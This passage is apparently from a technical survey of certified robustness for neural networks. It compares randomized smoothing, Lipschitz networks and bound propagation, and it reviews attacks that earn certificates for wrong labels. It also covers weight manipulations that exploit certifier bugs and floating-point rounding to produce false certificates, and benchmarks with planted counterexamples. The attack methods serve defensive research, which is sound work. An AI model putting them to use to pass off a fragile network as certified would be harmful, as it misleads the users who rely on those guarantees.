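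Some systems apply a language model to data other than ordinary text. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) adds Gaussian noise to numerical measurements of network traffic, so its certificates cover small changes in those measurements, not changes in wording. Accuracy under attack exceeded certified accuracy by up to 30 points, which the paper attributes to computing the certificates from only 200 samples. But it computed the attacks against a different model, so weak attacks may explain part of the gap.

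All of these certificates apply to a choice among fixed classes, such as "harmful" or "harmless". A chatbot gives free-form answers, so there is no fixed list of classes for which to count votes. Computing time is another obstacle. At one second per run, 10,000 runs of a language model would take almost three hours for a single input.

### Comparison with bound propagation

| | Bound propagation | Lipschitz networks | Randomized smoothing |
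|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | Certain | Certain | At least 99.9% confidence per certificate |
| Cost per input | Two passes for intervals; up to many minutes with branch and bound | One pass | Usually 10,000 to 100,000 passes |
| Usual norm | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ2 |
| Requirements | Access to all layers; special training for useful radii | Special layers and training | Any classifier that copes with noise |
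| Scale of useful certificates | Mostly small networks and pictures up to 64 × 64 | ImageNet, 2 billion parameters | ImageNet, existing large models |

"Certain" assumes that the program computes the bound or the Lipschitz constant correctly, despite rounding and possible coding errors.

Smoothing certifies by far the most images in ℓ2. At radius 1 on ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues certified 54.3 percent of images and LipNeXt certified 22.4 percent. On CIFAR-10, a fine-tuned version of the 2022 method certified 65.5 percent at radius 0.5, while the largest LipNeXt certified 55.8 percent at the smaller radius of 0.42. Part of the difference arises because the smoothing method's classifiers were trained on additional real images.

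For ℓ∞, how smoothing compares with bound-trained networks depends on the radius. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.43 contains the ℓ∞ ball of radius 2/255. The smoothed classifier that certifies 65.5 percent of images at ℓ2 radius 0.5 therefore matches the best bound-trained networks at 2/255, which certify 65 to 66 percent. Its ordinary accuracy is 91 percent, compared with 79 to 84 percent for those networks. At 8/255, the required ℓ2 radius is 1.74. Sun and colleagues certified about 9 percent of images at 1.75, whereas bound-trained networks certify about 35 percent at 8/255. SortNet, a Lipschitz network designed for ℓ∞, certifies 40 percent.

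Hu and colleagues argue that even a 0.1 percent chance of a false certificate rules out smoothing where security is critical. Their claim that reducing this chance takes many more samples is overstated. If 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies agree, lowering the chance to one in a million with the same samples reduces the certified radius by only about 1 percent. Cohen and colleagues also found that certified accuracy depends little on the confidence level.

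Their objection to smoothing's computation time is stronger. A Lipschitz network can certify every frame from a camera as it arrives. At 30 frames per second, 180 new frames would arrive while even the 6-second version of smoothing certified one. Smoothing is better suited to decisions that can wait, such as screening uploaded pictures, or to systems whose owners cannot retrain the classifier.

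## What a certificate does not promise

Bound propagation, Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing all guarantee that the prediction stays the same within a stated radius. None of them shows that the prediction is correct. If a network confidently mistakes a turtle for a whale, a certificate means only that it makes the same mistake on every picture within the radius. Brau and colleagues point out that certifying correctness would require knowing the true label while the network is in use, and that no current method is close to doing this. Researchers can leave wrong predictions out of certified accuracy only because their test inputs have labels.

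An attacked input can therefore receive a certificate too. In the example network, the origin belongs to class A and lies at ℓ∞ distance 0.5 from the boundary. Suppose an attacker moves the input to (1.5, 0), where the margin is −2 and the prediction is B. The boundary is now 1.0 away, so a perfect verifier would certify twice the radius for the attacked input as for the original.

### Does certified robustness imply security?

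In *Position*, Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet make a system secure. Papers usually describe a certified radius as a distance within which no adversarial example exists, which assumes that the input is unaltered. In a deployed system, the input may already have been attacked, and the radius may then be the distance back to the correct class. Their extreme case is a classifier that gives every input the same class with a constant vote share of 0.75, so that it certifies every input but its certificates are useless. They conclude that the only reliable signal for an operator is a missing certificate. They also warn of "security theater", since a company that hears "guarantee" may neglect its other protections.

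A certificate does protect against attackers who stay within the radius, as Cullen and colleagues concede. This holds even if the system receives only the altered input, because a certificate around that input also covers the unaltered original. The operator cannot tell whether an attack took place, but knows that any attack within the radius did not change the prediction.

An attacked input whose prediction has changed therefore lies farther from the original than its own certified radius. In the example above, the attacker moved the input by 1.5 and the radius is at most 1.0. So a system that accepts only predictions certified at radius ε rejects every successful attack of size ε or less. If it accepts a wrong answer, either the network was already wrong about the original or the attacker changed the input by more than ε.

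The argument and the reply are compatible, so the remaining dispute is about how people will use certificates. Cullen and colleagues consider two objections: that partial protection is better than none, and that today's methods are meant for specialists who understand their limits. They answer that the word "guarantee" may mislead non-specialists. This is plausible, but they present it as a risk to study and do not measure it. The technical problem is more concrete, since many real attackers have no reason to stay within a small ℓp ball.

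### Certificates for wrong labels

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, designed the Shadow Attack, which deliberately leaves the ball. It searches for a change that makes the network choose a wrong class and gives that wrong answer a large certified radius. The attack doesn't limit the ℓp size of the change, but it penalizes abrupt differences between neighboring pixels, large overall shifts in color, and changes that affect red, green and blue differently. The changes resemble soft shadows across the picture.

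The attack succeeded against randomized smoothing on every image for which the classifier gave an answer. A version restricted to gray shadows succeeded on 98.5 percent. The table compares the average certified ℓ2 radii of unaltered and attacked images.

| Data | Noise σ | Unaltered images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
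| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the wrong answers had larger radii than the answers for unaltered images at every noise level, so an operator could not filter out the attacks by requiring a large radius. On ImageNet, the wrong answers had larger radii only at the lowest noise level, and only slightly. Ghiasi and colleagues tried just ten of ImageNet's 1,000 classes as targets to save computation, so a fuller search might have produced larger radii.

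The attack also worked on CIFAR-10 networks trained with CROWN-IBP. At a radius of 8/255, the larger networks correctly classified and certified about 29 percent of unaltered images on average, while the attack obtained a certified wrong label for about 33 percent. At 2/255, the paper's table gives 46 and 50 percent, but its text gives about 15 percent for the attack.

All of these certificates are correct. Each attacked image lies outside the certified ball around its original, and its own certificate guarantees that nearby images get the same wrong label. Ghiasi and colleagues point this out and present the attack as a warning against treating a certificate as evidence that a label is right.

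### Published radii can help an attacker

If a system publishes its certified radii, an attacker learns where not to search. Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Et Tu Certifications*, built an attack that uses the radii in two ways. While the prediction is still correct, the radius shows how large a step must be to have any chance of changing it. Once the prediction is wrong, the radius shows how far the input can move back toward the original and still be misclassified.

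The table compares the attack with PGD and other methods on smoothed classifiers at σ = 0.5, with perturbation sizes measured in ℓ2.

| Data | Success rate, PGD | Success rate, guided by radii | Median size, PGD | Median size, guided by radii |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 91% | 90% | 2.17 | 2.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | 92% | 91% | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| ImageNet | 82% | 63% | 2.05 | 1.14 |

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the guided attack found changes 7 to 10 percent smaller at almost the same success rate. The reduction appears larger on ImageNet but is harder to interpret, because the medians include only successful attacks and the guided attack failed on many more images, which may have been the ones that need large changes. The guided attack took 4.5 seconds per ImageNet image, compared with 51 seconds for PGD.

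Cullen and colleagues recommend that systems publish only the predicted class. Hiding the radius is not enough for a smoothed classifier, because anyone who knows the vote shares and σ can recompute it. Publishing only the class helps against outsiders with limited access, but not against an attacker who has the network and can compute the radii directly, and most work on certification assumes an attacker with that access.

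The attack does not weaken the guarantee, since every adversarial example it finds lies outside the certified radius. It also helps measure robustness, because finding closer adversarial examples narrows the range in which the minimum adversarial distortion can lie. On CIFAR-10, its adversarial examples were typically 56 percent farther away than the certified radius, compared with 72 percent for PGD at the same noise level.

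### Errors in the certifying program

A certificate can be false if the program that computes it contains a mistake. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found three flaws in a published program by Leino and colleagues that certifies networks from their margins and Lipschitz constants.

The most damaging flaw was in how the program calculated each layer's Lipschitz constant. The program repeatedly multiplies a vector by the layer's weight matrix and its transpose, then rescales the vector to length 1. Over many rounds, the vector turns toward the direction that the layer stretches most. To avoid dividing by zero, the program adds 10^−9 to the vector's length before rescaling. If the weights are small, this addition can be larger than the length. The vector then shrinks in every round, and the estimated constant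 comes out too low. For a layer with a single weight of 10^−5, the program returned about 9.4 × 10^−6 instead of 10^−5.

To show the consequences, Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary MNIST network with an accuracy of 98.45 percent and no special robustness. They shrank the weights of one layer and enlarged those of the next to compensate, so the network still computed essentially the same function. The program then reported that 98.42 percent of the test images were correctly classified and certified at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images. Someone could publish such a network online, and users who checked it with this program would think it was extremely robust.

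Another coding error made the program certify an input at any radius if all classes had the same score, although such an input lies exactly on the decision boundary. The remaining flaw came from rounding. For weights around 10^−38, close to the smallest numbers that the usual 32-bit format can store accurately, the program computed a Lipschitz constant of zero and then certified every input at every radius.

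Even without these flaws, the method could not guarantee a valid certificate. A certificate needs an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, but the method's estimate approaches the true value from below and may still be slightly too low when the program stops.

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks a proof that the code meets its specification. The new program approaches the Lipschitz constant from above and calculates with exact fractions. On an MNIST network trained for certification, it certified 95.74 percent of test images at radius 0.3, nearly as many as the older program's 95.76 percent. Computing the Lipschitz constants was slow, taking 17 minutes for the MNIST network and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network, but each certificate then took only about 8 milliseconds.

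### Rounding inside the network

The Dafny proof covers the certifier but assumes that the network calculates with exact real numbers. In practice, networks use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, so the computer rounds after almost every operation. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) showed that this rounding can make certificates false even when they come from the verified certifier.

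Murray found false certificates for all three of the ordinarily trained networks that Tobler and colleagues had used, but only at radii of about two millionths or less. At the usual radii, a search among images with standard 8-bit pixel values found no counterexample to the certificate of any test image.

The result changes if an attacker can choose the weights. Murray added a constant of one million to every unit in the MNIST network's last hidden layer and adjusted the output layer to subtract its effect. In exact arithmetic the two changes cancel almost perfectly. In 32-bit arithmetic, numbers near one million are 1/16 apart, so adding a million to a margin of 0.02 and then subtracting it gives 0. The altered network still classified 98.33 percent of test images correctly, and the verified program certified 9,549 of the 10,000 images at radius 0.3, but Murray found counterexamples for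 24 of them. Similar changes to the Fashion MNIST (clothing images) and CIFAR-10 networks produced 204 and 370 false certificates.

A larger Lipschitz constant cannot solve this, because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray instead adds a separate allowance for rounding. The certifier accepts an input only if, for every rival class,

margin > L · ε + E,

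where L is the Lipschitz constant of that margin in exact arithmetic and E is a proven limit on how much rounding can distort the margin anywhere in the ball. The new certifier rejected every certificate that Murray had refuted.

Allowing for rounding errors lowered the certified share of test inputs by 0.2 to 6.1 percentage points on five of six networks, and from 46.1 to 18.9 percent on CIFAR-10. Running the CIFAR-10 network at higher precision beforehand to measure its rounding errors raised the share to 33.0 percent. The allowance did not lower the share with 64-bit numbers, but with 16-bit numbers the method certified no inputs.

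Accounting for rounding can reduce certified accuracy more in bound propagation, where the allowances for error build up through the layers. Murray tested GPUPoly, a verifier of this type, on the same CIFAR-10 network with a smaller set of allowed input changes. Accounting for rounding lowered certified accuracy from 41.3 to 3.0 percent, even though the test deliberately underestimated the rounding errors.

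According to Murray, most other verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, assume exact arithmetic. The experiments suggest that the practical danger is small for a developer who certifies a network trained in-house. The danger is greater for a network from an untrusted source, because someone may have chosen its weights to exploit rounding.

### Tests with planted counterexamples

Researchers can easily detect a false claim that a network is fragile by running the network on the claimed counterexample. A false proof of robustness is harder to detect, because when no other program finds a counterexample, the proof may be correct or the attacks may be too weak. In the 2023 verification competition, the verifier Marabou marked every property in a benchmark of vision transformers as proved. The organizers later found these results unsound.

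In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) addressed this by training networks to have known, hidden counterexamples. For each chosen input, they picked a random point near the edge of the permitted ball and trained the network to misclassify that point by a small margin. They also used adversarial training to make the network resist attacks elsewhere in the ball. They kept only the counterexamples that neither AutoAttack nor a PGD attack with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each could find. This left 206 counterexamples in 26 networks. A program that reports a proof of robustness for any of these inputs is wrong.

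The test exposed errors in three established verifiers.

| Verifier | Networks with false proofs | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Two with average pooling | An error in a shared software library |
| NeuralSAT | The same two | The same error |
| Marabou, 2023 version | Two vision transformers and one network with tanh units | Unknown; possibly the connection to an outside solver |

Average pooling replaces each small window of an image with its average. The shared library assumed that the window always moves by its own width, so it calculated wrong bounds whenever windows overlapped or left gaps. Its developers have since corrected the error. Comparing verifiers with each other can miss such errors, since two programs that use the same faulty code can produce the same false proof.

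The benchmark's inputs have at most 75 values, so it may miss errors that occur only in large networks. On most of its networks no verifier made a false claim, but the verifiers also left many cases unsettled, and those cases cannot reveal mistakes. The planted counterexamples also show the limits of attacks, since AutoAttack would have counted all 206 networks and inputs as robust.

### Checking answers in the competition

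The verification competition has adopted this kind of test. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every SoundnessBench problem had a counterexample, so any reported proof probably indicated a bug. The answers are also known for the SAT ReLU benchmark, where half of the 100 logical formulas have a solution and half do not.

The 2026 rules for counterexamples are stricter as well. The input must lie exactly within the permitted set, and Ladner and colleagues run the network on it with one fixed version of a standard program. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is valid and refutes any rival's claim to have proved the property. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the verifier that submitted the counterexample still gets full points, but its rivals receive no penalty. This prevents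 a correct proof from being marked wrong because of a rounding difference. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the verdict in such borderline cases may still depend on the software that runs the network.

Eight of the 13 programs gave answers that the organizers counted as incorrect in the main track.

| Program | Incorrect answers or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
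| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |

Not all of these are false proofs, because the count includes cases where a program reported a violation without supplying a counterexample. Agate is an early prototype. Vibecheck had no recorded errors in more than 3,100 answers, and neither did PyRAT. A program with no recorded errors may still have bugs, because a false proof goes unnoticed if the correct answer is unknown and nobody finds a counterexample.

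### Proofs that another program can check

Formally verifying an entire verifier would take a lot of work, since programs like α,β-CROWN are large and change every year. An easier approach is to have the verifier output a proof and check it with a small, separate program. Errors in the verifier's search then don't lead to false certificates, because the checker rejects invalid proofs.

For the example network at ε = 0.4, branch and bound proved the property with three branches: the first unit off, both units on, and only the first unit on. In such a proof, the verifier would record these branches and a linear lower bound on the margin for each. The checker has to confirm that the branches cover the whole ball, that each bound is valid in its branch, and that its minimum is 0.2. The check does not depend on how the verifier chose which unit to split or how many of its attempts failed.

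Ladner and colleagues name such proofs as a long-term goal for the competition, but the proofs are not yet a general solution. Zhou and colleagues note that existing methods work only with particular verifiers, and a long search produces a long proof to store and check. A checked proof about exact arithmetic also doesn't account for rounding inside the network.

Lipschitz certificates are easier to secure because the calculation is short, but the proof may still not cover every part of the system. Murray checked the theory behind the new certifier with Rocq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, but wrote the certifier in ordinary Python. Murray developed both with AI tools and audited the definitions and theorem statements. The Python code reproduces the results of Tobler and colleagues' verified program in exact arithmetic, which is good evidence that the code is correct but not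 a proof.

### One trained network and one set of inputs

Certified accuracy describes one trained network on one set of test inputs. Training starts from random weights and processes the examples in random order, both determined by a number called the seed. To study how much the seed matters, Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on MNIST and ten on pictures of the surface of Mars, where the task is to recognize frost. Within each group, only the seed differed. They ran α,β-CROWN on 100 test inputs per network, with a limit of five minutes per input.

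| Data | ℓ∞ radius | Average share certified | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

The standard deviation measures how far a typical network is from the average. For ordinary accuracy, it was only 0.06 points on MNIST and 0.2 points on the Mars pictures. The contrast with certified robustness is partly a result of the design, because Le and Cao stopped training each network when it reached a set accuracy. But it shows that networks with nearly identical accuracy can have very different certified robustness.

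The MNIST figures look less extreme as distances. Around a radius of 0.007, the average certified share falls by about 30 points for every 0.001 added to the radius. A 29-point difference between two networks therefore corresponds to a difference of roughly 0.001, or 14 percent, in the radius they withstand. Reporting certified accuracy at several radii would show this.

Le and Cao compare their results with 11 papers on certified robustness that reported improvements of 2 to 10 points without confidence intervals. They conclude that such improvements are unconvincing. The lack of intervals is a fair criticism, but the comparison is limited because Le and Cao's networks had ordinary training, while many of the 11 papers trained networks for certification or used other methods such as smoothing. Certified training leaves far fewer unstable units, so its results may vary less between seeds.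 The five-minute limit may also add variation, since some networks may be harder to verify without being less robust.

A developer could train several networks and keep the one with the best certified accuracy. To see whether such an advantage carries over to new inputs, Le and Cao compared each network's results on the first 50 inputs with its results on the other 50. On MNIST, the correlation between the two was at least 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement. On the Mars pictures, it was as low as 0.31. Small samples may explain much of the weaker correlation. With 50 inputs, chance can shift a percentage near 50 by about seven points, which is similar to the difference between most of the Mars networks.

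A network's certificates remain valid when a developer chooses it as the best of several, because each certificate is a proof about that particular network. But the certified accuracy that led to the choice is likely to be an overestimate, so the developer should measure it again on inputs not used in the selection. If the developer retrains the network, even with the same data and settings, the old certificates no longer apply.
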